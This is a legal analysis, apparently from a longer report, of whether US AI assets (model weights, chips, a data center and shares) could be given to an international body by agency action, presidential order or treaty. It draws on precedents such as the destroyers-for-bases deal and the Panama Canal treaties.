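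Whether the transfer disposes of property would depend largely on its terms. If the body had to keep the copy on machines that the United States could shut off, and could not share it, the arrangement would resemble the revocable licenses that agencies have long granted. If the body could alter the weights and pass them on, it would have something close to an irrevocable and transferable license, which the Attorney General said required authorization from Congress. Because the other members of the hypothetical body could outvote the United States on whether to share the copy, the laboratory's lawyers would be unwise to approve the transfer without a statute authorizing it.

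### Publishing a federal model

If giving a copy of a model's weights to one body disposes of property, then posting them on the internet must also, since that ends secrecy permanently and for everyone. If neither is a disposal, an agency can publish its models without Congress's approval, subject to other laws such as those on classified information.

The history of patents supports publication more than the Attorney General opinions would suggest. Kreeger wrote that the government could open its inventions to the public "at will", either by offering everyone a free license or by publishing the invention without seeking a patent. Even then, publication could permanently prevent an invention from being patented, because nobody could get a patent if they applied more than a year after the invention appeared in print.

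The Departments of Agriculture, the Interior, War and the Navy, along with the Bureau of Standards, went further and dedicated patents they already owned to the public, giving up the right to exclude anyone. Kreeger noted that this practice was hard to reconcile with the Attorney General's view that agencies could not grant irrevocable licenses, but he did not resolve the conflict. The practice may show that a gift to everyone is not a disposal, or only that nobody had a reason to sue. Congress expressly authorized dedication for one class of inventions in the Synthetic Liquid Fuels Act of 1944.

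Publication arguably deserves more lenient treatment than a gift to a single recipient, because the taxpayers who paid for the model get the same access as everyone else. A 1947 Attorney General's report, which Kreeger edited, recommended making all government inventions freely available. It suggested that an agency might grant conditional licenses in exceptional cases, such as when only one dominant company could use an invention or when an invention "must be guarded against careless or improper use".

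Oddly, under the old practice an agency therefore has a better claim to publish a model to the whole world than to give it privately to an international body, although the private transfer is much easier to control. The exception for careless use partly addresses this problem, since a dangerous model would seem to fall within it. But the exception was a policy recommendation and gave no agency new power to dispose of property.

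### Shared machines, split keys and open-ended loans

Real agreements would probably mix these forms. The United States might, for example, reserve a tenth of a federal supercomputer's hours for the body. If the laboratory running the supercomputer could cancel the reservation, this would be ordinary access and clearly not a disposal.

A binding ten-year reservation of computing time is harder to classify. The body would never possess the machine, so it would not have a lease as the U.S. Supreme Court defined one in *Gratiot*. But the United States could not use the reserved hours for anything else during those ten years, and *Gratiot* linked short terms to Congress's freedom to change its plans. A lawyer could also argue from *Ashwander* that computing hours, like a dam's electricity, are the product of a federal machine and so federal property. The natural reply is that computing is a service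 because there is nothing to own until the machine runs, though one could say much the same of electricity.

The 10,000 chips might instead stay on American soil while the body decides what they run. Their location matters little. If federal staff operate the chips and can refuse an instruction, the United States still has possession and is using its own property for the body's benefit. If the body has exclusive control for a fixed term, it has a lease in substance. *Gratiot* was about land, but the Court described land as only one kind of property under the clause. A right to repossess the chips after a breach would not change the result, because the lead-mine contract had such a term and was still a lease. If the body's control has no end date and the United States cannot reclaim the chips, the government keeps little more than title, and a court would probably call that a disposal.

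Whether joint custody of encrypted weights disposes of property is less certain. Two parties can encrypt a file so that neither can unlock it without the other's part of the key. If the United States also keeps a working copy, the body has received nothing it can use, and no disposal can occur until the United States releases its part of the key. If the United States instead destroys every other copy to prove that it has given up sole control, it still owns the drives but can no longer run the model without the body's consent.

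That veto might be a property interest. A landowner who promises a neighbor not to build on a field can give the neighbor a lasting right in the field, even though the landowner keeps title and possession. The 1924 test also supports this view, because the arrangement plainly reduces the government's control. But the body could not use the model alone either, and the patent opinions don't address an owner who restricts its own use of its property. An agency could reasonably argue either side.

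A loan of chips with no return date is a gift if the United States cannot demand them back. If it can do so at any time, the body's position resembles that of the settlers whom Congress allowed to stay on public land in 1807 as "tenants at will", although Congress had passed a statute in their case. Because chips age much faster than land, a loan that nobody calls in for several years could give away most of the value of the $400 million purchase without any conveyance. A court could disregard the label "loan", as the Court disregarded "license" in 1840, but it would want evidence that the parties never expected the chips to come back.

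The government could also keep its 10 percent shareholding and let the body vote the shares. A proxy that the agency could cancel at any time would resemble a permit. An irrevocable proxy would give the body most of the influence that comes with the shares, and by analogy with the patent opinions, an agency should not grant one without authority from Congress.

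## Whether the President can give property away alone

A President who could not get a statute through Congress or a treaty through the Senate might try to give AI assets away by sole executive agreement or by ordering an agency to hand them over. The Attorney General opinions on patents suggest that an agency would need authority from Congress to comply with such an order. The general rule for executive officers comes from a dispute over a tax bond.

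### The rule against disposal by officials

In 1920 the tax authorities billed a taxpayer for an extra $29,128 of income tax for 1917. To delay collection while contesting the bill, the taxpayer gave the local tax collector a $38,000 bond, on which the Royal Indemnity Company promised to pay whatever proved to be due. The amount due was $8,223.38 in tax and $4,169.07 in interest. In December 1926 the company paid only the tax, with a note saying that this settled everything. The collector returned the bond and told the company that its liability had ended. The government later sued for the interest.

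In *Royal Indemnity Co. v. United States* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a tax collector could not release the company from its obligation. The Court explained that the Property Clause gives Congress the power to "release or otherwise dispose of" federal rights and property. Subordinate officers have that power only if an act of Congress confers it or if it is implied by other powers Congress has granted them. By statute, only the Commissioner of Internal Revenue could settle a tax debt for less than the full amount, and only with the Treasury Secretary's consent. An implied power to do the same would have let the collector bypass both officials.

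Relying on the collector's word did not protect the company. The trial judge thought it unfair to charge more interest after the collector returned the bond and the government delayed its suit, but the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the extra interest. An international body would run a similar risk if a laboratory director signed over 10,000 chips without authority. The signature would not transfer title, and a later administration could demand the chips back, though it might have trouble recovering them if the body had immunity from suit.

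The rule applies expressly to "subordinate officers", and the President is not one. The justices did not have to decide what a President may do, but they placed the power to dispose of property in Congress and mentioned no share for the President. A President who claimed such a power would have to find it elsewhere in the Constitution, most likely in the President's role as Commander in Chief or powers over foreign affairs. Attorney General Robert Jackson had considered both sources nine months before the decision.

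### Fifty destroyers for bases

In May 1940, Winston Churchill asked President Franklin Roosevelt to lend Britain 40 or 50 old American destroyers. Britain needed them to guard against a German invasion and to protect its shipping. By mid-August, Roosevelt had decided to trade 50 of them for the right to lease bases in British territories. The two governments made the deal on September 2, and Roosevelt sent Congress a message about it the next day. In *Message of President Roosevelt to the Congress*, Roosevelt (1940) described the bases in Newfoundland and Bermuda as gifts and the rest, from the Bahamas to British Guiana, as payment for the ships.

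Three laws seemed to forbid it, as Casto (2010), in *Attorney General Robert Jackson's Brief Encounter*, explains:

- The Espionage Act of 1917 made it unlawful, while the United States was neutral in a war, to send out a warship intended for one of the warring countries.
- The Walsh Amendment of June 1940 barred the disposal of any naval equipment unless the Chief of Naval Operations certified that it was not essential to American defense.
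- The Vinson Amendment of July 1940 barred the disposal of naval vessels "except as now provided by law".

Congress passed the two amendments after it learned of a plan to send Britain torpedo boats and heard rumors that destroyers might follow.

Jackson first planned to use an old law that let the Navy sell ships it found "unfit for further service". The Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Harold Stark, refused to make that finding. According to Casto's *Serving a Lawless President* (2021), he said it would be false, because the British would not be so eager to have unfit ships.

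The final opinion, *Acquisition of Naval and Air Bases in Exchange for Over-Age Destroyers* (Jackson 1940), therefore relied on one sentence of an 1883 statute. The statute set out how the Navy was to appraise and sell ships, and barred any other manner of sale "unless the President of the United States shall otherwise direct in writing". The Supreme Court had ruled in *Levinson v. United States* (1922) that this exception covered the manner of a sale as well as its price. Jackson concluded that the President could dispose of naval vessels as he found necessary in the public interest.

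On this reading, the Vinson Amendment did not prevent the transfer, because the 1883 statute was already law. The Walsh Amendment only added the requirement of Stark's certificate. In a preliminary draft of the opinion, which Casto reprints, Stark was to certify that the destroyers were not essential given the bases the United States would get for them. A ship that was still useful could therefore count as not essential if the Navy received something more valuable in return.

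The Espionage Act was harder to avoid. In June, Jackson had advised that it prohibited the transfer of twenty motor torpedo boats still under construction. He used the international law of neutrality to explain why the destroyers were different. A neutral country could let its citizens sell an existing warship to a country at war, but it had to stop its shipyards from building one to that country's order, because the yards would then be serving as a base for naval operations.

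Jackson read the act as drawing the same line. The act also covered a ship that the sender had "reasonable cause to believe" a warring country would use, and nobody doubted that Britain would use the destroyers. But Jackson applied that test to when a ship was built or armed, not when it left port. The old destroyers had not been built for Britain, though finishing the torpedo boats for delivery there would have counted as building them for Britain. He added that a broader reading would leave no purpose for a neighboring section, which let the President detain armed ships until satisfied that they would not fight before reaching port.

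### What the critics said

The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin wrote to the *New York Times* that no Attorney General had ever written such a dangerous opinion. He thought Jackson had given the President a power to set aside acts of Congress. Casto believes that Corwin misread the opinion. The preliminary draft did assert that, in the view of "many authorities", Congress could not limit the President's power to dispose of the ships. Casto checked the works it cited and found that none supported such a general power. The final opinion omitted the assertion, and Jackson later wrote that he had ruled the President "could go as far as Congress authorized and no farther".

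Jackson's published opinion is less clear-cut than that account. He wrote that the 1883 statute had "recognized and confirmed" a right of the President, which suggests that the right existed before the statute. He also questioned whether Congress could constitutionally make the Commander in Chief depend on a certificate from his own subordinate. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *Destroyers For Bases Agreement, September 2, 1940*, presents his argument as one about the Commander in Chief's broad discretion over military property. A later President could quote those passages, but Jackson avoided relying on them to override a statute.

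Other critics objected to how Jackson read the statutes. They included the international lawyers Herbert Briggs and Edwin Borchard, who published *The Attorney General's Opinion on the Exchange of Destroyers for Naval Bases* (1940). Casto cites both for the argument that acts of Congress prohibited the transfer. Casto adds that until Stark refused to cooperate, every lawyer who had considered the 1883 sentence, including Jackson, thought it applied only to ships the Navy had struck from its register as unfit.

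In 2010, Casto called Jackson's use of that sentence "at best, dubious." In the later essay, he calls it frivolous and the sale illegal. "Frivolous" may be too strong, because the Court in *Levinson* did read the President's discretion broadly. But *Levinson* concerned how the Navy could sell a ship, whereas Jackson needed authority to sell ships the Navy still considered fit. Jackson later agreed there was a "respectable argument" against his conclusion.

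The deal survived largely for political reasons. Jackson expected Congress to take six to eight months to approve it, while Britain faced invasion within weeks. Roosevelt had sounded out members of Congress and found no serious opposition. He also announced the deal publicly, so Congress could have reacted if it objected. In March 1941, Congress authorized much more aid in the Lend-Lease Act.

### Moving AI hardware in an emergency

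The destroyers opinion would be of limited help to a President who wanted to ship the 10,000 chips to the international body within a week. The 1883 provision it relied on covered Navy vessels, so the President would need another statute to transfer computers.

Such a statute might require an official to certify that the agency no longer needs the property. An official whose chips are in constant use would be in Stark's position, and the international body's desire for the chips would be evidence that they are still useful. The President could pressure the official or find a more willing one, but a false certificate would give anyone challenging the transfer an obvious argument.

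Jackson's reasoning also depended on the United States receiving naval bases in return for its destroyers. A gift would bring no comparable asset to offset the loss. The President could argue that the United States would be safer if the body controlled dangerous AI systems, but that benefit would be harder to certify than the value of a base in Trinidad, especially if other members could outvote the United States on how to use the chips.

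Jackson also stressed that the agreement with Britain contained no promises that the United States would have to carry out later, and that Congress remained free not to spend money on the bases. That reasoning would not cover an agreement to supply the international body with replacement chips every two years or to pay its electricity bills.

The distinction between old destroyers and new torpedo boats has little bearing on AI, because it came from a neutrality law about warships. No similar rule makes an old chip easier to give away than one still on order. A chip's age would matter only as evidence that an agency could do without it.

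A President can move federal property quickly. In a 1941 opinion on training British pilots, Jackson quoted a treatise's statement that the President could send naval vessels wherever he thought expedient. By analogy, the President could order the armed forces to install their own chips at an American base near the body's headquarters. American personnel could then run the body's programs, and cut off its access if necessary, without the United States disposing of any property.

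### Long practice, claims settlements and a borrowed crown

Presidents have sometimes gained power over federal property because Congress let them exercise it for many years. In 1909 President Taft withdrew more than three million acres of public land in California and Wyoming from new oil claims, although Congress had opened such land to them by statute. The Supreme Court upheld the withdrawal in *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915). The Court counted at least 252 earlier executive orders that had reserved public land. Because Congress had known of the practice and never objected, the Court presumed that it had consented.

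Taft's order kept the land in federal hands, and Congress could have reopened it at any time. A gift of chips would take that choice away from Congress. Presidents also have no comparable practice of giving away valuable federal equipment without a statute. The obvious precedent, the destroyers deal, was a single transaction, and Jackson claimed statutory authority for it. Congress can also withdraw its implied consent, as it did in the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976, which repealed the implied power that the Court had recognized in *Midwest Oil*.

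Presidents also settle claims with foreign countries by executive agreement. To free the American hostages in Iran, the United States agreed in January 1981 to release frozen Iranian assets and to send American claims against Iran to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that said Iran owed it more than $3 million, sued to prevent this. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act authorized the order to transfer the assets. No statute specifically authorized the President to suspend lawsuits against Iran, but the Court upheld the suspension too, because Congress had long accepted the settlement of claims by executive agreement.

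The assets belonged to Iran and the claims to private companies, so none of that property was the United States' own. The practice better supports a presidential power to dispose of property when the government gives up its own claim, because *Royal Indemnity* treated the government's right to payment as something only Congress could release. Even then, the President is settling a dispute, whereas a gift of chips to the international body would not settle one, because the United States owes that body nothing.

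The Hungarian crown was a physical object, but the United States did not own it. At the end of the Second World War, Hungarian guards gave the medieval crown of St. Stephen to the U.S. Army for safekeeping, and it later went to Fort Knox. When President Carter decided in 1977 to return it to Hungary, then under communist rule, Senator Bob Dole sued, arguing that the return required a treaty. In *Dole v. Carter* (1977), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit refused to intervene because it considered the matter a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Hungary got the crown back in January 1978.

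The United States had always treated the crown as Hungary's property. Carter gave up American custody of it but no federal title, so the Property Clause did not bar him from doing so. Because the court did not rule on the merits, *Dole* is weak authority for any presidential power, and it does not support giving away property that the United States owns.

### Youngstown and the five assets

Jackson joined the Supreme Court in 1941. In *Youngstown*, the 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, he wrote a separate opinion that courts now use as the standard test of presidential power. He sorted the President's actions into three categories, which Casto traces to his experience as Attorney General:

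1. When Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the President's power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the President must rely on the office's own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where both branches may have authority.
3. When the action conflicts with the expressed or implied will of Congress, the President's power is "at its lowest ebb". The action is lawful only if the Constitution gives the President a power over the matter that Congress cannot limit.

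A sole executive agreement giving away the hypothetical package would fall outside the first category, because it would rest on the President's authority alone. If a statute authorized the gift, the President could rely on that statute.

The President's strongest argument falls in the second category, but it is still weak. Casto places Roosevelt's *acquisition* of the bases there because no statute allowed or prohibited it and the President had foreign affairs powers to rely on. But the Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property. Even when Congress is silent, the President needs an independent power to give property away, and neither *Midwest Oil* nor *Dames & Moore* supplies one.

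Congress has passed general laws on how agencies may part with property, so a gift that ignored those laws would probably fall into the third category. The President would then need a power that Congress cannot limit, and Casto finds general agreement on only a few in foreign affairs, such as negotiating treaties and recognizing foreign governments. Being Commander in Chief would not be enough. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), which arose from an undeclared naval war with France, Congress had authorized the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. The President ordered the Navy to also seize ships coming from those ports, and the Supreme Court held that he could not go beyond the statute.

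The President could therefore deliver very little of the package alone:

- **(a) The laboratory's weights.** The President could probably let the body run the model on machines that the United States can shut off. Whether the President could send a copy for the body to keep and share depends on the unsettled question of whether that is a disposal.
- **(b) The chips.** The President could not transfer title, but could offer the body computing time that the United States can end when it likes.
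- **(c) The data center and its land.** The President has the weakest case here, because land is what the Property Clause was mainly written for. The most the President could offer is a permit that the government can cancel.
- **(d) The shares.** The government could vote them in the body's interest, or give the body a proxy that it can revoke. To transfer the shares themselves, the President would need a statute.
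- **(e) The seized weights.** If the government has possession without title, the President could return the weights to the developer, much as Carter returned the crown to Hungary. The President could not give them to the international body unless the developer agreed, and in that case the gift would come from the developer.

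## The Panama Canal treaties and the House's demand for a vote, 1977–79

A President who cannot give away federal property alone can try to do so by treaty, without a House vote. President Carter did this with the Panama Canal. Many House members fought him for two years, first in hearings and in court, then over the laws and money the treaty required.

The United States had controlled the Canal Zone, a strip of land across Panama, since a 1903 treaty gave it use of the Zone in perpetuity. The canal opened in 1914. According to Solicitor General Wade McCree's *Brief for the Defendants in Opposition*, the 1903 treaty caused lasting friction. In January 1964, 21 Panamanians and 3 Americans died in riots over flying Panama's flag in the Zone, and President Johnson decided to renegotiate. The talks lasted thirteen years. On September 7, 1977, President Carter signed two treaties, one handing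 over the canal to Panama and the other guaranteeing its neutrality.

### What the treaty gave Panama, and when

The text of the canal treaty appears in an appendix to the D.C. Circuit's *Edwards v. Carter* (1978), the federal appeals court decision in one of the lawsuits it provoked. The property passed to Panama free of charge, in stages:

| When | What passed to Panama |
|---|---|
| When the treaty took effect (October 1, 1979) | The Panama Railroad, and most Zone property outside the areas that the United States kept using |
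| Whenever the United States stopped using an area | The property in that area |
| When the United States made it available | Certain housing for Panama's armed forces |
| December 31, 1999 | The canal itself, with the remaining land, buildings and operating equipment |

The treaty conveyed whatever "right, title and interest" the United States "may have" in this property, without guaranteeing that it had any. The two governments therefore did not have to settle whether the United States owned the land in the Zone or only had the right to use it. Panama also agreed to protect the United States against claims by third parties. Similar wording would suit the laboratory's model weights in the invented package, since it is unclear what the United States owns in them.

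A new federal agency, the Panama Canal Commission, would run the canal until the end of 1999 under a board of five Americans and four Panamanians. Panama would receive 30 cents per ton of shipping, a fixed $10 million a year, and up to $10 million more in years when the canal made enough money. It would also get $10 million a year for services such as policing and fire protection. Unlike a canal, AI chips would lose nearly all their value over a twenty-year handover.

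### What the property was worth

Estimates of the property's value varied widely. John Murphy, a New York Democrat, chaired the House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries, which was responsible for the canal. At an August 1977 hearing, recorded in the committee's *New Panama Canal Treaty* (1977), he put the canal's market value at $2 billion to $4 billion and that of American defense assets in the Zone at $3 billion to $6 billion. He added about $2 billion in payments, loans and guarantees to Panama, for a total of $7 billion to $12 billion.

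Four states that later sued gave a lower figure. Their *Motion for Leave to File Complaint in Original Action* (Kidwell, Turner and colleagues, 1977) estimated that replacing the buildings and other improvements would cost more than $3.5 billion. Their *Complaint* (1977) put past spending on construction and maintenance at more than $1.5 billion.

The best-known estimate of the canal's value is $8 billion, which Judge George MacKinnon cited in his dissent in the D.C. Circuit case. He took the figure from page 99 of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's February 3, 1978, report on the treaties, and thought the canal's earning power made it worth even more.

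The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. The states gave the cost of building the facilities and of replacing them, while Murphy estimated what the canal would sell for. His total also included future payments, most of which would come out of canal revenue. Without the payments and loans, his range is $5 billion to $10 billion, which is consistent with MacKinnon's figure.

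### Bell's opinion and Murphy's hearing

American and Panamanian negotiators announced an agreement in principle on August 10, 1977. The next day, Attorney General Griffin Bell sent the State Department an opinion that the President and Senate could dispose of the property by treaty. Kidwell and colleagues described Bell's opinion as the administration's main legal support and cited a 1924 Attorney General's opinion against it.

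Murphy's committee met on August 17, during a congressional recess, and only ten members attended. Murphy complained that the executive branch had ignored the House's role in disposing of federal property. He promised that "not a centimeter" of the Zone or any other American property there would go to Panama unless the House approved first. Carroll Hubbard of Kentucky, another Democrat on the committee, said that both houses would have to ratify the treaty.

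The witnesses included the chief negotiators, Ellsworth Bunker and Sol Linowitz, and the State Department's legal adviser, Herbert Hansell. The House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries printed Bell's opinion in the hearing record, so members could read the administration's legal case.

Murphy also objected that the United States would receive no tangible assets in return for the canal, whereas Roosevelt had at least obtained bases for his destroyers. In three months Murphy had received more than 10,000 letters and other messages against giving up the canal, and only a handful in favor.

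Carter did not change course. On September 16, he sent the treaties to the Senate alone.

### The lawsuits

Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina and other opponents had sued Secretary of State Cyrus Vance before there was a treaty to challenge. A district court dismissed the case in March 1977. The appeals court agreed in May that the dispute was not ready for a decision, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in June.

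In October, after Carter had signed the treaties, opponents started two more cases. One group tried to go directly to the Supreme Court, which can hear some cases involving states without waiting for a lower court. Their *Complaint*, also titled *Helms v. Vance*, named as plaintiffs:

- four senators: Helms, James McClure, Strom Thurmond and Orrin Hatch
- Representative Daniel Flood of Pennsylvania
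- the states of Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana and Nebraska
- the president of a union local for federal employees, who lived in the Canal Zone
- Indiana's attorney general

They asked the Court to declare that only Congress could dispose of the canal. They argued that the treaty route would deny the states' representatives a vote and that the payments to Panama would raise canal tolls by more than 200 percent.

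Only the four states asked the U.S. Supreme Court for permission to file the complaint, and the Court listed the case as *Idaho v. Vance*. McCree replied that the states had no sovereign interest of their own at stake, and that the President and Senate could dispose of the property by treaty in any event. On January 16, 1978, the Court refused permission in a one-sentence order without reasons, leaving open whether the House had a right to vote.

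Mickey Edwards, an Oklahoma Republican, and fifty other House members filed *Edwards v. Carter* in the federal district court in Washington on October 3, 1977. They wanted a declaration that Carter had to submit the treaties to the House as well as the Senate. The suit had sixty plaintiffs by the time of the ruling.

Judge Barrington Parker, who had struck down the government's rules on exclusive patent licenses four years earlier, dismissed *Edwards v. Carter* on February 20, 1978, holding that the plaintiffs lacked standing. In his *Memorandum Opinion*, he wrote that House members could still introduce and vote on their own bills about the canal, even if that was harder than voting on a text from the President.

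The appeals court heard the case quickly because the Senate was already debating the treaties. On April 6, it ruled 2 to 1 against the House members. The majority rejected their claim on the merits without deciding whether they had standing. It held that the President and Senate could convey the canal by treaty. Judge MacKinnon dissented and would have required the House's approval.

Less than two weeks later, on April 18, the Senate consented to the canal treaty by 68 votes to 32, one more than it needed. The Supreme Court declined to review *Edwards* on May 15, according to the case-law site Leagle. That ended the case, but a refusal to review a decision does not mean the justices agree with it, and the Court has not adopted the appeals court's holding.

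McClure had also asked GAO, Congress's audit office, whether the House had to take part. GAO's *Role of the House of Representatives in the Ratification Process* (1978) is dated May 25, too late to affect the Senate's vote or the lawsuit.

### Carter needs the House after all

The treaty was due to take effect on October 1, 1979, when the two federal bodies that ran the canal and governed the Zone would stop operating there. The treaty provided for the Panama Canal Commission to take over the canal, but Congress had to set it up by law. The Commission also needed money, and even the majority in *Edwards* had said that a treaty cannot appropriate funds. So the House had a vote on whether the United States could carry out the treaty, though the courts had denied it a vote on the treaty itself.

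The administration's bill was H.R. 1716. The House Judiciary Committee's *Panama Canal Treaty Implementation* (1979), from an April 1979 hearing, lists it alongside two rival bills, one of which, H.R. 111, eventually became law. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, has counts for the main contested votes on H.R. 111. The count for final passage comes from The Harvard Crimson's *House Approves Creation Of Canal Zone Board*.

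| Date in 1979 | Vote | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 17 | House: agree to the terms for debating the bill | Passed, 200–198 | Voteview |
| June 20 | House: strike the enacting clause, which would kill the bill | Failed, 97–315 | Voteview |
| June 21 | House: make Panama pay for military construction caused by the treaty | Failed, 210–213 | Voteview |
| July 26 | Senate: require Congress to authorize transfers of canal property | Failed, 41–56 | Voteview |
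| July 30 | House: tell its negotiators to insist on various House provisions | Passed, 307–98 | Voteview |
| September 26 | House: pass the final bill | Passed, 232–188 | The Harvard Crimson |

The House came much closer to changing the terms than to killing the bill. If two members had switched sides on the June 21 amendment, the House's bill would have charged Panama for something the treaty's negotiators had not agreed to. Time's *House backs Panama treaties* reports that the conservatives' tactic of denying the money needed to meet American obligations "very nearly succeeded".

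The House passed its version of the bill on June 21. Carter welcomed the vote, but in *Panama Canal Treaties Statement on House of Representatives Approval of Legislation* (1979) he said the bill still needed changes to be fully consistent with the treaty. House and Senate negotiators then worked out a compromise, which the House rejected on September 20, eleven days before the deadline.

The White House responded that the United States needed legal authority by October 1 to exercise its rights to operate the canal, and called it "inconceivable" that Congress would let the canal close even briefly. The negotiators tried again, and the House approved their new version after the treaty's supporters argued that another defeat might cause trouble in Panama. Carter signed the Panama Canal Act on September 27.

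### What the House won

The Act deals directly with the constitutional dispute. Section 1503 required Congress to approve transfers of property to Panama, and section 1504 gave that approval, subject to conditions (Carter, 1979, *Panama Canal Act of 1979 Statement on Signing H.R. 111 Into Law*). The House's negotiators probably insisted on this requirement, since the Senate had voted down a similar one in July.

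Carter signed the bill but maintained that the treaty was "self-executing with respect to the transfer of property" and that he needed no further authority from Congress. The transfers could go ahead under either theory, so nobody had to resolve the disagreement. Both sides can therefore cite the canal as precedent, a later President for transferring property by treaty and a later House for doing so under an act of Congress.

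Section 1504, whose current text is at 22 U.S.C. 3784, let the Secretary of State convey the railroad and certain other Zone property on October 1, 1979. Before any later transfer, the President had to send Congress a report identifying the property, certifying the state of Panama's compliance with the treaty, and explaining the timing. The section barred any transfer of the canal itself before December 31, 1999. Carter also mentioned a 180-day notice requirement, which the current text does not contain.

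These conditions gave Congress information and time to object, but they followed the treaty's timetable. Congress had more room to bargain over money. The treaty promised Panama up to $10 million a year from any surplus, and the Act listed costs the Commission had to pay first, so a long enough list could have left no surplus. Carter said he understood the listed costs to be ordinary operating and maintenance costs, which the treaty already allowed the Commission to deduct.

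In 1977 Murphy promised to keep every centimeter of the Zone from Panama unless the House agreed. He later helped pass the bill and got congressional approval written into the law, but the House did not stop the transfer or secure payment for the property.

The House's bargaining position was weaker than the close votes suggest. On Carter's reading of the treaty, the railroad and much of the Zone would pass to Panama on October 1 whether or not Congress acted, but without a law the United States would lose its own authority to run the canal until 1999. A refusal by the House might therefore have hurt American interests more than Panama's. It would also have put the United States in breach of its obligations under international law.

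A treaty that gave AI assets to an international body might leave the House with less leverage than it had over the canal. The agency has already paid for the 10,000 chips in the hypothetical package, so delivering them would require little new spending beyond packing and shipping. Transferring the shares would cost almost nothing. If the President and Senate can lawfully transfer these assets by treaty, the House would have few practical ways to stop a single, immediate handover.

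The House would have more leverage if the treaty also committed the United States to replace old chips, pay for the data center's electricity or set up a federal agency to help run it. Each of those promises would need money or legislation. An international body that depended on them would have good reason to want the House's approval before accepting the gift, even if American courts did not require that approval.

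## Whether a treaty can dispose of property without the House

In *Edwards v. Carter* (1978), a case about the Panama Canal treaty, the D.C. Circuit held that Congress's power to dispose of federal property is not exclusive, so a self-executing treaty can also transfer that property.

The argument for that conclusion comes from the majority's opinion and from Attorney General Bell's, which is in the 1977 hearing record of the House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries. It has five premises:

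1. A treaty can take effect as law on a subject that Congress also has power to regulate, unless the Constitution reserves that subject to Congress.
2. The words of the Property Clause do not reserve disposal to Congress.
3. The clause's place in the Constitution suggests that it divides power between the federal government and the states, not between the branches of the federal government.
4. The Framers expected treaties to give up territory, and they declined to require the House's consent.
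5. Court decisions and past treaties support the same conclusion.

In his dissent, Judge MacKinnon accepted much of the first premise and disputed the rest.

### Overlapping powers

For the first premise, Bell relied mainly on *United States v. The Schooner Peggy* (1801). A 1798 statute let American ships seize armed French vessels and bring them to court for condemnation, the ruling that makes a captured ship a lawful prize. In 1800 the American ship *Trumbull* captured the schooner *Peggy*, and a court condemned her. During the appeal, a new treaty required the United States and France to return captured ships that were not yet "definitively condemned". The Supreme Court applied the treaty instead of the statute, so the *Peggy* went back to France. Under the statute, the United States would have kept half the proceeds and the *Trumbull*'s crew the other half.

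Congress had the power to make rules about captures and had made one, but the treaty took effect without new legislation. Bell cited later cases in which the Court treated treaties on customs inspections and trademarks the same way.

MacKinnon agreed that the two powers overlap. In his view, the President and Senate could promise the canal to Panama, but title would not pass until both houses of Congress approved. He would have required that approval only for the parts of the treaty that disposed of property. He classed disposal with taxing and spending, where a treaty needs an act of Congress to carry it out. The majority accepted that rule for taxing and spending, while Bell saw no need to take a position even on those.

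In *Helms v. Vance* (1977), the treaty's opponents also asked the Supreme Court to declare that, even if the power was concurrent, a treaty could not override existing statutes. *Peggy* is a serious obstacle to that argument because the treaty in that case displaced an earlier statute. *Disposal by Treaty of United States Property Rights in Panama* (1967), a Library of Congress study, gives the general rule that if a treaty and a statute conflict, the later one prevails in American courts. Courts are reluctant to find such a conflict, so a treaty that gave away AI chips would need to make clear that it displaced the ordinary statutes on federal property. Congress could also pass a later law to block a transfer that had not yet happened, but the United States would then be breaking its promise under international law.

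### "Shall have Power"

The Property Clause provides that Congress "shall have Power" to dispose of federal property. Article I, Section 8 uses the same words for foreign commerce, which treaties have long regulated. The majority in Edwards v. Carter contrasted this wording with the rules that "No Money shall be drawn from the Treasury" except under appropriations made by law and that all revenue bills must begin in the House. The drafters evidently used more restrictive language when they wanted to exclude other methods, such as treaties.

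MacKinnon thought the word "shall" made Congress's power over property exclusive. This argument is weak, because the same word introduces Congress's power over foreign commerce. His better argument was that the same sentence also gives Congress power to make "needful Rules and Regulations" for federal property. Making such rules is legislation, so he read the power to dispose of property as legislative too. Herbert Hansell of the State Department had already answered this at the 1977 House hearing, where he said that treaties could also make rules for federal territory, even for the District of Columbia.

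The power to declare war is harder for the majority to explain. The Constitution uses the same "shall have Power" wording to grant it to Congress, but, as MacKinnon noted, everyone seemed to agree that a treaty cannot declare war. The majority replied that declarations of war have a unique drafting history, and that the United States had never been in a formally declared war without a declaration by Congress. MacKinnon pointed out that the second statement is true by definition. The drafting history may be unique, but by relying on it the majority concedes that "shall have Power" can describe an exclusive power. The wording therefore permits the majority's reading of the Property Clause but does not require it.

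### The clause's place in Article IV

Congress's main list of powers is in Article I, but the Property Clause is in Article IV, which deals mostly with the states. The clause comes directly after the rule on admitting new states. The Library of Congress study argued in 1967 that this placement suggests a division of power between the federal government and the states, and Hansell made the same argument ten years later.

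MacKinnon called this answer incomplete. He argued that once the Constitution gives a power to the federal government, some branch must exercise it, and the Property Clause names Congress. Article IV also lets Congress admit new states, and he asked whether anyone thought the President could admit one by treaty. He added that the rules on revenue bills and appropriations are also outside the main list of Congress's powers, yet those powers are exclusive to Congress.

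The clause's position therefore gives neither side much support. It helps explain why judges have so often called Congress's power exclusive when a state tried to interfere with federal land. But a clause written mainly to settle land disputes with the states could still assign the power to one federal branch.

### What the Framers rejected

The Constitutional Convention debated the treaty power in September 1787, about a week after it adopted the Property Clause. A September 4 draft let the President make treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. On September 7 the delegates exempted peace treaties from the two-thirds rule, so a simple majority of senators could have approved them.

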